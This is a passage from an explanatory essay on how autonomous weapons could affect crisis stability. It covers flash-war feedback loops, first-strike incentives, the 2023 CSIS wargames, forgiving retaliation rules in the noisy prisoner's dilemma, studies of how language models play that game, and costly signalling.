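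Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test this interaction beforehand, since rivals do not let each other's weapons take part in their exercises. They cite the Amazon book and the flash crash as evidence that interactions between algorithms already get out of control this way. They also point out that people could stop those events. One seller corrected the book's price, and authorities can impose rules on everyone trading in the stock market, but no such authority has power over two states at war.

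Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, makes the same comparison in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He writes that regulators manage flash crashes with circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share when its price moves too quickly, and that battlefields have nothing similar. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he asked whether there could be something like a flash war that people would struggle to control.

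The evidence does little more than raise the question of whether two real weapon systems would amplify each other's responses. The argument gives good reasons to expect a short loop time and a long human delay, but neither work shows that the loop gain would exceed 1, and no one has published a measurement of it. The point about testing is stronger than the comparison with markets. A military can measure its own response ratio but, like the bookseller profnath, it cannot work out the gain without knowing its rival's ratio, which the rival has good reason to keep secret.

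Altmann and Sauer also limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. A swarm may do terrible damage to an opponent without them, but the opponent has no automatic system to respond at the same speed.

### What would slow or stop it

If each side waits for an attack to arrive before answering it, the attack's travel time adds to the loop time, as the table shows. The table assumes that software decides in two seconds and a person in two minutes. All the figures are illustrative, though the 20-minute flight time is within the 10–30 minutes that Altmann and Sauer give for a ballistic missile.

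| Setting | Travel time, one way | Round trip if software decides | Round trip if people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Drones 300 metres apart, firing bullets | 0.3 seconds | 5 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Ships 100 kilometres apart, firing missiles at 300 metres per second | 5.6 minutes | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ballistic missiles | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 44 minutes |

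Automation makes the drones' loop about 50 times faster but shortens the ballistic missile loop by only 9%. A headquarters that needed ten minutes to stop the missile exchange could still do so before the first round trip finished. Bombers and cruise missiles, which can take hours to reach their targets, leave even more time.

This objection fails if a system responds to a launch without waiting for the impact. The loop time then shrinks towards the time needed to detect a launch and order another. If each round trip takes four seconds, 300 fit into a 20-minute flight, so both sides could commit their arsenals before the first warhead landed. But this could happen only if both governments let software launch ballistic missiles on warning, which is a much bigger step than letting a drone return fire.

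Ammunition also runs out. Suppose each side begins with one shot, has 100 in total and is in a loop with a gain of 1.26. The side that fired first runs out during the fifteenth round trip. With the four-second loop, that is about when the supervisor who needs a minute intervenes. The limited supply prevents unlimited growth, but in this case only after the machines have fired almost everything they have.

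Equipment and orders also limit how much each side can fire. A launcher can fire only so many missiles at once, and a programmer can cap the number. But swarms may reach the limit very quickly. If every shot provokes three opposing drones to fire once each, successive volleys contain 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 shots, and the next would need 243. Two swarms of 100 drones each that answer every two seconds would reach their limit ten seconds after the first shot.

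These limits make a very fast local clash more plausible than a flash war in the full sense. Once two swarms have destroyed each other, the fighting can spread only if other automated systems are set to widen it or if people decide to continue. In the severe crisis that Altmann and Sauer imagine, leaders who already expect war might well see the loss of a swarm as the start of it and decide to continue, but that human decision could take hours.

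Market trades are also much cheaper to repeat than strikes. Changing the price of a book costs nothing, and nobody bought the copy listed at $23.7 million. A strike uses up an expensive weapon and may provoke retaliation or drive away a government's allies, so commanders have more reason than booksellers to set low limits on automatic replies. But market errors are easier to correct. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas a strike cannot be undone. Low prices also attract buyers, which helps a market recover, but a burning ship gives neither side a similar reason to stop.

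Some scholars doubt that war will ever move at machine speed. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) jokes that such a war is always ten years away. It argues that over the past half-century, armed forces have come to depend more on information systems and have had more trouble coordinating, while their conflicts have dragged on. Since 2023, drones that pick their own targets have made such a war seem less distant, but the paper's argument has held up reasonably well. For example, people still planned the strike on Zaporizhzhia.

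Decision speed is most likely to be the limiting factor when opposing weapons are within range, each is set to return fire, and a shot arrives in less time than a person needs to think. Drones shadowing each other at a few hundred metres meet these conditions, and small boats in a narrow channel might too. With swarms, one shot could also provoke many replies. On computer networks, an attack can arrive almost instantly and a program can often repeat it easily, so travel time and limited ammunition offer much less protection there.

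## Speed and the incentive to strike first

Speed can also weaken crisis stability before anyone has fired. If one swarm of drones can destroy another before it fires back, the incentive to strike first grows, even when every sensor is working properly.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Suppose the North's and the South's drones are both vulnerable to a surprise attack. Neither side wants to attack, but the North thinks the South might. The South can see that the North is nervous and might therefore strike. The North can work this out, which gives it a better reason to be nervous than it had at the start.

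In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Thomas Schelling, an economist writing for RAND, asked whether fears of this kind could act as a "multiplier" on a small initial chance of attack between two rational players who fully understood their predicament.

A simple game shows when the North should wait. Each side decides whether to wait or strike without seeing the other's choice. The table gives invented values for what each outcome is worth to the North.

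| | South waits | South strikes |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 0 | −60 |
| North strikes | −10 | −50 |

Let D be how much the North prefers continued peace to a successful first strike, here 0 − (−10) = 10. Let F be the extra loss from being struck first rather than striking at the same time, here −50 − (−60) = 10. If p is the chance, as the North sees it, that the South will strike, then waiting gains D with probability 1 − p and costs F with probability p. Waiting is better when

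(1 − p)·D > p·F, which means p < D/(D + F).

With D and F both at 10, the North should wait unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. Now suppose that a surprise attack would destroy nearly all its drones, lowering its payoff in that case from −60 to −140. F rises to 90, and the threshold falls to 10/(10 + 90) = 10%. The North values peace as much as before, but believing there is a one-in-eight chance of an attack is now enough to make it strike first.

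### How a small doubt spreads

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models a conflict in which neither side knows how aggressive the other is. An attacker loses c, a value only its own leader knows, and gains μ if it catches the other side waiting. A side that waits and is attacked loses d. In the terms above, D = c − μ and F = d − c. A leader whose c is below μ has a negative D and attacks whatever the other side does. Baliga and Sjöström call such leaders dominant strategy hawks.

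Suppose that leaders' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with μ = 5 and d = 110. Only 5% of leaders are hawks, and the other 95% would keep the peace with a peaceful opponent. But a 5% chance of meeting a hawk is enough to make every other leader with a cost below 10.25 attack out of fear. That raises the chance of attack to 10.25%, which makes leaders with costs up to about 15.8 attack too. After 15 rounds of this reasoning, war is certain because everyone attacks, even the most peaceful leader, who would have waited if the chance of attack had been below 90%.

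The spread can stop if some leaders would rather be attacked than attack, which happens when d is below 100. The share of leaders who attack is then

(μ/100) / (1 − (d − μ)/100).

The share is 20% when d = 80, 50% when d = 95, and 100% when d = 100. The formula has the same form as the one for a steady exchange of fire, with (d − μ)/100 in place of the loop gain. When this quantity is already close to 1, a modest increase in the damage from a surprise attack can therefore greatly increase fear.

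Real leaders do not reason 15 steps ahead, and nobody knows how their costs are distributed. The model is still useful because it does not rely on anyone making a mistake.

Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can help prevent a first strike if hawks are rare, even though a hawk will say whatever makes its opponent wait. Moderately tough leaders care most about matching what the other side does, so they send a hostile message, and both sides then know what will follow. Hawks and the most peaceful leaders both send a friendly one. When two leaders exchange friendly messages, each therefore knows that the other is not moderately tough. Fear would have spread through the moderately tough leaders, so once they are ruled out, the peaceful leaders can risk waiting.

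In *Causes of War*, a later survey, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) consider not mobilising as a stronger signal. A side that has visibly left its forces unready cannot attack, so its rival can believe the signal. Again, some leaders will risk being unready if hawks are rare enough. A drone swarm that is always ready to launch removes this signal, because its owner has no mobilisation to forgo.

### Why crises may be steadier than this

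The Cold War produced fewer pre-emptive attacks than the simple game would lead us to expect. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell studied games in which striking first is an advantage but nobody ever strikes. He found four general conditions that guarantee this outcome, and argued that strategists had paid too much attention to the first-strike advantage alone.

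Part of the explanation is that even a successful nuclear first strike leaves the attacker exposed to devastating retaliation, which makes D very large. If D is 1,000 and F is 90, the threshold is about 92%.

Timing also affects the incentive to strike first. In a crisis that unfolds move by move, only one side can strike first, so the two sides' chances of being struck first cannot add up to more than 100%. If each would strike only when it thought the other was more than 50% likely to strike first, at least one has no reason to strike. The other can work this out, so it has no reason to strike either. With three rivals, the threshold has to be above two-thirds, because either of two others could strike each one first.

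The leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model lack this protection because they choose at the same moment and can all attack at once. Weapons that strike within seconds make a crisis more like that model, because neither side has time to see that the other has held back.

The simple game also allows only two choices. A government that fears an attack can usually concede something, move its forces out of reach, or call the other side. Software has these options only if its designers included them.

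Fear of a first strike may even prevent smaller wars. In a model from Trager (2024), *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, presumably because leaders avoid fights that could escalate. But such caution only prevents wars that someone decides to start, and it would not have stopped the Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado jet after misidentifying it as a missile.

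### What faster weapons change

Faster attack raises F, because the victim loses more before it can respond. It also tends to lower D, because a surprise attack is more likely to succeed. The 2024 survey by Baliga and Sjöström models this as a contest over a territory worth 1, which the two sides currently share equally. Suppose war reduces each side's payoff by 0.4 and attacking reduces the attacker's payoff by a further 0.05. If striking first gives a 60% chance of winning, a first strike is worth 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, compared with 0.5 for peace, so D is 0.35. F is 0.05, and the threshold is 87.5%. If faster weapons raise the chance of winning to 80%, D falls to 0.15, F rises to 0.25, and the threshold drops to 37.5%.

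Not every fast weapon has this effect. An interceptor that reacts more quickly reduces the damage from being struck first, and so lowers F.

A side that fears being too slow can strike first, or it can authorise software or local commanders, before a crisis begins, to respond. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how leaders may come to fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear would favour both delegation and launch on warning, in which a side fires before an incoming attack lands.

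Before 1914, the timetables of Europe's armies created a similar incentive to strike first. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised, Germany therefore attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not directed against Germany. Baliga and Sjöström cite this as an example of a war that began out of fear, but their later survey notes that the historian Fritz Fischer attributed the war to German plans for expansion. Under either explanation, the timetable gave Germany a reason not to delay its attack.

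Delegating launch decisions to machines can make one side less willing to strike first and the other more willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the North and the South each have D = 10 and F = 90, and that each sees a 6% chance of a deliberate attack. Their thresholds for striking first are 10%, so both wait. The North then allows its drones to launch on warning. Most of them would now escape a surprise attack, so the North's F falls to 30 and its threshold rises to 25%. But a false alarm could now send those drones against the South. If the South puts the chance of that at 5%, its total chance of being attacked is 1 − 0.94 × 0.95, or about 10.7%, which is above its 10% threshold, so it strikes first.

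The North's order could also deter the South, which has less to gain from a surprise attack if it knows that the North's drones would escape and hit back. Raising the South's D from 10 to 20 lifts its threshold to 18%, so it waits. The order therefore helps only if it makes retaliation more believable by more than it makes an accident more likely. A confirmation step that cuts false alarms would reduce the risk of an accident, but it would have to be quick enough for the drones still to escape.

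Dependence on vulnerable equipment also creates an incentive to strike first. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies the capability/vulnerability paradox to digital forces. If a powerful swarm needs one satellite link to coordinate its attacks, its owner will want to use it before losing the link, while the opponent will want to cut the link before the swarm attacks. If the swarm could keep working without the link, both sides would have less reason to strike first, but the swarm would also be harder to recall.

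### How automation could buy time

Automation can also raise the threshold for launching a strike. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and staff need eight to detect and confirm the launch, leaders have 12 minutes to decide. Software that did the same work in two minutes would give them 18. Horowitz makes this argument without the numbers, and thinks the extra time could reduce the pressure to respond hastily to a false warning. The benefit depends on the software being right, and developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks because there are almost no real ones. The benefit also depends on the government using the extra minutes to check the warning rather than to launch sooner.

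Automation may also help retaliatory forces survive. An uncrewed aircraft or submarine that stays out for months is harder to catch at its base than one that has to return regularly. This reduces F, but it also leaves a nuclear weapon on a vehicle with nobody aboard to deal with unexpected problems.

Other writers worry that AI will help an attacker find the submarines and mobile missile launchers on which retaliation depends. Horowitz doubts this. A launcher that has been found can still move while the attacker passes on its position and sends a weapon, and the attacker would have to destroy all of a country's launchers at nearly the same moment. Small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike could succeed in the near future, but a government that believes its launchers are exposed may still act on that fear.

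Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that states would be more willing to accept risky automation if they feared losing their ability to retaliate. Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon between the two papers, still holds this view in 2026 and suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate than the United States. If he is right, the average effect of automation matters less than which states adopt it. States with a high F have the most to gain from automatic launch, and they are already the closest to striking first.

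The 2026 paper also argues that people tend to trust a new technology too much, so officers might accept a warning they should have questioned. After some accidents, they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and ignore a system that would have exposed a false alarm. Their trust comes to match its performance only with experience. Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous, though he calls his model notional and accepts that some technologies skip the initial period of excessive trust.

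His reassurance depends largely on the idea that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear use. He concedes that Russia, which has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is a large exception. He also says there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether AI makes nuclear crises more or less stable.

### The 2023 crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment in which the Washington research institute ran two tabletop games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State. Both Green and Purple had nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a first strike.

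The researchers randomly split the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence on Purple's AI. One group learned how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had such systems. The game then moved through three rounds:

- In the first, players chose three responses to a growing crisis from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
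- In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in the allied country, killing four Green advisers, and players chose a military response and which part of Purple's command network to attack.
- In the third, Purple struck widely at both countries, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS concluded that the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on strategy. The two groups of players did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose in the first round, how forceful those responses were, or which part of the network they attacked. They also did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, and many looked for ways to talk to Purple's leaders.

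These games cannot establish that the level of AI makes no difference, because the researchers did not vary it. The groups differed in what they knew about Purple's AI, but neither faced a rival with no AI or a much more advanced one. CSIS recommends adding such groups in future games.

The sample was also too small to rule out large effects. Suppose the groups had 14 and 15 players, and 40% of one and 60% of the other would typically choose a forceful option. By a standard approximation, a study of that size would have only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The chance would be good only if the figures were closer to 25% and 75%. The study was probably even less sensitive than this, because players discussed the crisis within their groups and their choices were not fully independent.

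Another limit is that the games did not test Schelling's problem, in which two nervous sides drive each other to attack. The researchers scripted Purple to escalate every round whatever Green did, which made the players' choices easier to compare but meant that Green's fear could not make Purple more afraid. Players also had time to talk, while the concern about autonomous weapons is that there would be no time. The games still provide some evidence that experienced officials do not panic merely because a rival uses AI.

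One difference was statistically significant. In the third round, the players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose a harder conventional attack, while the others preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way to back down. Some in the first group argued for escalating to end the fighting sooner, and CSIS interprets the group's choice as an attempt to make up for what they did not know. This fits the threshold model, in which uncertainty can make an attack seem more likely and raise the expected loss from waiting. But CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be about 26%.

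## Rules for retaliating when mistakes happen

A government that never strikes first still has to decide how to respond to a strike. If it retaliates every time, it will sometimes retaliate for an accident, but if it never does, a hostile neighbour has little reason to stop. Game theorists usually study this choice with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. For two armed rivals, cooperating means holding fire and defecting means attacking. The table shows the usual payoffs, with the North's points first.

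| | South holds fire | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| North holds fire | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| North attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a side always scores more by attacking. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other side holds fire, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. But if both attack, each gets 1 point, when each could have had 3 if both had held fire. If the game continues, the prospect of retaliation can keep both from attacking.

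The best-known rule for retaliating is tit for tat, which holds fire in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Those tournaments had no errors in carrying out a move or in perceiving the other side's move. Such errors are called noise, and they are tit for tat's main weakness. Axelrod's *TourExec-Doc* (1996) documents a program that reruns all 63 rules from the second tournament with as much noise as the user chooses.

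### One mistaken attack

Suppose both sides play tit for tat and the North attacks by mistake in round 2.

| Round | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds fire | holds fire |
| 2 | attacks by mistake | holds fire |
| 3 | holds fire | attacks |
| 4 | attacks | holds fire |
| 5 | holds fire | attacks |

Both sides have followed their rule exactly since round 2, and they will keep taking turns attacking until one of them makes another error. They average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the South mistakenly holds fire in round 5, peace returns. If the North mistakenly attacks in that round, both sides attack every time from then on.

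We can find the long-run average by tracing who copies whom. The North's move in round 10 copies the South's in round 9, which copied the North's in round 8, and so on. These moves form one chain, and the remaining moves form another. Each chain switches between peace and attack whenever an error occurs in it. If an error is as likely to turn peace into attack as attack into peace, each chain spends half its time in each state. The chains are independent, so each of the four outcomes in the payoff table occurs a quarter of the time, and each side averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

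The chance that a side holds fire declines over time at any error rate above zero, and a lower rate only slows the decline. If 1% of moves go wrong, the chance in round n is ½ + ½ × 0.98ⁿ, which is 91% in the tenth round and 57% in the hundredth.

Tit for tat does even worse if false alarms can start attacks but no error, such as a missile failing to launch, ever stops one. Both chains then eventually switch to attacking and stay there, and the average falls towards 1.

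### How much a side can safely forgive

Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage caused by mistakes without inviting exploitation. Under generous tit for tat, each side leaves a fixed share q of the other's attacks unanswered, chosen at random. The share must be small enough that an opponent would not profit from attacking on purpose.

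The generous side responds only to its opponent's last move, so the opponent needs to compare just three plans: always hold fire, always attack, or alternate.

- Alternating gains T − R = 5 − 3 = 2 points in each round of attack. In the next round, when the opponent holds fire, it meets retaliation with probability 1 − q and then gets 0 instead of 3. Attacking does not pay if (1 − q) × 3 is at least 2, so q can be at most 1/3.
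- Always attacking earns 5 when the generous side forgives and 1 when it does not, or 1 + 4q on average. This is no better than the 3 points of peace if q is at most 1/2.

With T, R, P and S for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the general limit is the smaller of the two:

q = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)]

Here the limit is 1/3, a result reached by Molander and later by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. The philosopher Patrick Grim recounts that in 1992 Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population in which successful rules spread, and found that generous tit for tat eventually beat plain tit for tat when there were errors.

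The formula assumes that the game will last a long time. If there is only a probability w of another round, the threatened retaliation may never come, and the limit falls to 1 − 2/(3w). This is 26% when w is 90% and 11% when w is 75%. If w is below two-thirds, even plain tit for tat cannot make an attack unprofitable.

### When only one side forgives

An armed force can change its own rule but not its rival's. Suppose the North forgives a third of attacks and the South plays plain tit for tat. The South attacks by mistake. The North retaliates with probability 2/3, and the South answers every retaliation, which gives the North another chance to forgive. The expected number of retaliations by the North is

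2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2.

If the South made the mistake, the North retaliates twice on average. The South answers each retaliation, so it also retaliates twice on average, and the exchange then ends unless there is a new error. If the North made the mistake, the South always retaliates at least once, and on average the South retaliates three times and the North twice.

Some exchanges last much longer than the average. After 13% of the South's mistakes, the North retaliates five times or more. The length also depends heavily on the forgiveness rate, q. After an error by the plain side, each side retaliates (1 − q)/q times on average, so a North that forgave only 10% of attacks would retaliate an average of nine times.

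The following long-run averages assume that 1% of all moves go wrong.

| Rules | North's average | South's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both play tit for tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Only the North forgives a third | 2.92 | 2.97 |
| Both forgive a third | 2.97 | 2.97 |

A single forgiving side is enough to recover nearly all of the loss. The forgiving side does slightly worse than its stricter opponent, which may be hard to defend at home, but much better than it would if it were equally strict. Once the North forgives, the South gains almost nothing for itself by forgiving too.

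### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Contrite tit for tat takes into account who attacked first, which the generous rule ignores. A side that has attacked by mistake accepts the retaliation without responding, so the North's error leads to one attack from the South and then a return to peace. The rule still retaliates against deliberate attacks, but it works only if the side that made the mistake recognizes it. The North's drone over the strait had mistakenly recorded that it was under attack, so the North had no reason to accept retaliation until an officer watched the video.

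Contrition also corrects only the contrite side's mistakes. If the South plays plain tit for tat and attacks by accident, a contrite North retaliates because its rule counts the retaliation as justified. The South then retaliates in turn, and the exchange continues.

Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the remedies in tournaments and simulations with random errors in carrying out moves. Generous tit for tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to these errors, while contrite tit for tat did better once the other players had adapted. A military planner who knows little about a rival's software is closer to the first situation.

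Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and switches after earning 1 or 0. If the North and the South both use this rule and the North attacks by mistake, the North earns 5 points and attacks again, while the South earns 0 and switches to attacking. Both then earn 1 point, so both switch again and peace returns. Nowak and Sigmund reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) that the rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations.

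This rule would be alarming in a weapon. After accidentally attacking a side that holds its fire, it keeps attacking because the attack scored well. Against a side that always attacks, it alternates between fighting and holding fire, which gives the attacker an average of 3 points a round, the same as peace would. Against tit for tat, a single error starts a repeating three-round cycle in which each side averages only 2 points a round.

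### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people handle this problem. Their 384 participants played a version of the game on computers at Harvard. In each round a player could keep 2 points or give them up so that the other player gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8. The computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, and players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when the other player's had.

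In games with errors and a benefit of at least 4 points, players kept cooperating in 63–67% of the rounds just after a partner's first defection. In a version with a benefit of 8 and no errors, they did so in only 42%. Players who had already retaliated resumed cooperation 32% of the time with errors and 19% without. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. Decisions took an average of 1.3 seconds, so this leniency did not require long deliberation.

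The researchers then estimated which of 20 rules people had used. With a benefit of 8 points, about 20% played tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. About 7% played plain tit for tat, and 23% always defected. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift. The next table shows how many points some of these rules would earn per game against the mix of rules people played.

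| Rule | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 1.53 | 29.67 |
| Tit for tat | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 28.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.72 | 25.36 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |

With the larger benefit, leniency beat tit for tat by only about 2%. Games lasted about eight rounds, too few for tit for tat's feuds to lower its score much. Constant defection did much worse, scoring 29% below the best score in the table. With the smallest benefit, however, constant defection scored highest. Forgiveness therefore makes sense when both sides have a lot to gain from peace, and a side that forgives needs some reason to think its rival has a lot to gain too.

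*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, made in 2016, which reproduced the main finding. In a separate experiment, reported in Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar's *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, errors likewise reduced people's cooperation with a strict tit-for-tat partner, and generosity helped to overcome the effect.

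### Language models in the same game

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models (AI systems trained on text) in seven tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, the model received the rules, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after that round. It then gave its reasons and chose a move. Each new phase included more copies of the successful players and fewer of the unsuccessful ones.

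In the last tournament, three models played against each other, against a program that infers its opponent's rule, and against a player that moves at random. The table compares the models' reactions with those of the fixed rules.

| Player | Held fire after an unprovoked attack on it | Held fire after attacking a side that had held fire |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 0% | 100% |
| Generous tit for tat | 33% | 100% |
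| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% |

"Unprovoked" is slightly too strong for the middle column. It covers every round in which the opponent attacked and the model did not, and some of those attacks were retaliation for something earlier.

The right-hand column is more direct evidence of whether a machine returns restraint. Tit for tat always stops attacking when the other side has just held fire, but Gemini usually attacked again. Because the two sides moved simultaneously, the opponent had often not yet been able to respond to Gemini's attack, so it might not have been showing restraint when it held fire. But an opponent that was deliberately holding back would have looked the same.

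Each match had a 10% chance of ending after any round, so the safe limit on forgiveness was about 26%. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave more often than that. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five, and GPT-4o mini with three. Claude gained a copy despite exceeding the limit, but Payne and Alloui-Cros ran the tournament only once, so a difference of one copy means little.

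In another tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so no threat of retaliation could make peace the better choice. Gemini held fire 2% of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so 96% of the time and died out.

These tournaments did not test accidents, because the software always carried out the models' own moves correctly. Their "noise" came from an opponent that moved at random. When the organisers kept reintroducing this random player, Gemini's forgiveness rate rose from 3% to 11% and GPT-4o mini's from 16% to 23%, which suggests the models adjusted somewhat to unreliable opponents.

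The models in these tournaments are several generations old as of late 2026. In newer tests, models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 490 one-off prisoner's dilemmas about AI risks, including one in which a defence minister must choose whether to limit or accelerate autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Because each dilemma is played only once, the test measures willingness to cooperate but not how models retaliate.

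*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated almost constantly in the repeated game, well above the human rate. When they kept the same opponent, people cooperated more and the models as a group cooperated slightly less. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that higher payoffs made Mistral Large more likely to defect and GPT-4o less likely.

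Memory seems to affect cooperation differently in models and people. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of the past a model could see, from nothing to the last 80 rounds, and reports that models cooperated less when they could see more. The Harvard participants looked further back when moves were unreliable, and many excused a first offence because of what they saw there.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closest to testing a single mistake. Its game resembles two firms choosing how much to produce, where the cooperative level is 3.75 units each and the competitive level is 5. When the experimenters forced one side up to 5.625, the model playing the other side retaliated with 5. When they then forced the offender down to 2.5, the model returned to 3.75. So a model can restore cooperation after a betrayal, but here it was responding to an unmistakable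 concession. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) includes accidents that only the acting side knows about in a simulated nuclear crisis.

### Where the game fits weapons badly

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that each side would gain from an unanswered attack, but many rivals would not. In the first-strike game between the North and the South, the North preferred peace to a successful surprise attack. When T, the payoff for such an attack, is below R, the payoff for peace, the formula for q gives a value above 1. A side that knew the other's preferences could then ignore every stray shot without tempting the other to attack. If T instead rises from 5 to 6, the limit falls to zero and neither side can safely forgive any attack.

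Every attack in the game also does the same harm. In practice, a side that ignored a third of attacks at random would ignore some that sank ships and answer some that missed. Commanders would sensibly ignore only small attacks instead, but a hostile rival could then keep its attacks just small enough to be ignored. The formula also accounts only for the attacker's gain, not for whether the victim can bear the loss. Interception reduces both the gain and the loss. If defences cut the value of an unanswered attack to the attacker from 5 to 4, the safe rate of forgiveness doubles to 2/3, and the forgiven attacks do less damage.

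Forgiveness that takes several rounds to work can easily come too late for drones, because a side that loses a round of the game can still play the next one, while a drone may be destroyed. Suppose each shot over the strait has a 20% chance of destroying its target, the South fires by mistake, the North forgives a third of shots and the South forgives none. The exchange then has a 47% chance of ending with both drones intact, compared with 80% if the North never returned fire.

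Real encounters also lack clear moves. Players in the game see what each side did in every round, but a patrol drone sees an aircraft that has not fired for two seconds, and someone has to decide how long it must go without firing to count as holding fire. Better information about intentions would help a great deal. In a related experiment by Rand and Fudenberg, the computer still altered some moves but showed each player what the other had intended. Most players responded only to the intention, and cooperation was about as high as in games without errors.

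Forgiveness works only on an opponent whose next move depends on what the other side just did. Against a side that always attacks, tit for tat earns 1 point a round, and so does the attacker. A side that forgives a third of the attacks earns 0.67 and gives the attacker 2.33. A calculating attacker would still prefer the 3 points of peace, but a drone with fixed orders and no antenna, like those sent to Zaporizhzhia, can't compare the two. An opponent that answers each attack with two is almost as bad. Forgiving a third of its attacks leaves a loop gain of 2 × 2/3, or about 1.33, so the exchange keeps growing.

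Some of the Harvard participants limited this risk by forgiving defections in two consecutive rounds but never cooperating again after a third. This protects against an opponent that cannot change, but it makes the conflict permanent if the three defections were accidents.

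## What machines signal, and what they fail to read

In Rand and Fudenberg's experiment, most players ignored a mistaken attack when they could see what the other side had intended. Governments cannot see each other's intentions, so they have to infer them from what a rival says and does. Statements are a poor guide because a bluffing government can say the same things as a sincere one. A costly signal is more informative because a government with other intentions would not send it.

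### Sunk costs and tied hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends money up front that it cannot recover whether or not it fights, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it creates a penalty for backing down later, usually by making a public threat that voters would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

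Suppose the South wants to know whether the North would fight for an islet in the disputed strait. A resolute Northern government values the islet at, say, 100, and an irresolute one at 20. If a patrol is enough to make the South give way, even the irresolute government will send one that costs less than 20, so only a patrol costing between 20 and 100 reveals resolve. A crewed ship might cost 30, counting the danger to its sailors. A drone that costs 3 reveals nothing, because both kinds of government would send it.

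The North could restore the signal by sending ten drones. Removing the crew makes patrols cheaper, but a government can still sink costs by sending more drones, and some drones are very expensive anyway. Money is a poorer substitute for a crew's other effect, which is to tie its government's hands. If sailors die, people at home will demand a response, and both governments know this beforehand. The loss of an empty aircraft creates much less of this pressure.

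Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost, those a government pays in instalments and those it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when low. A year of drone patrols resembles instalments, since each flight is cheap but the total may be expensive.

Software can commit a government to a threat more firmly than voters can, because leaders may have no opportunity to back down if a program will carry out the threat by itself. But a rival cannot see a software setting the way it can see a warship, and a government could announce an automatic response without ever switching it on.

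### RAND's wargame

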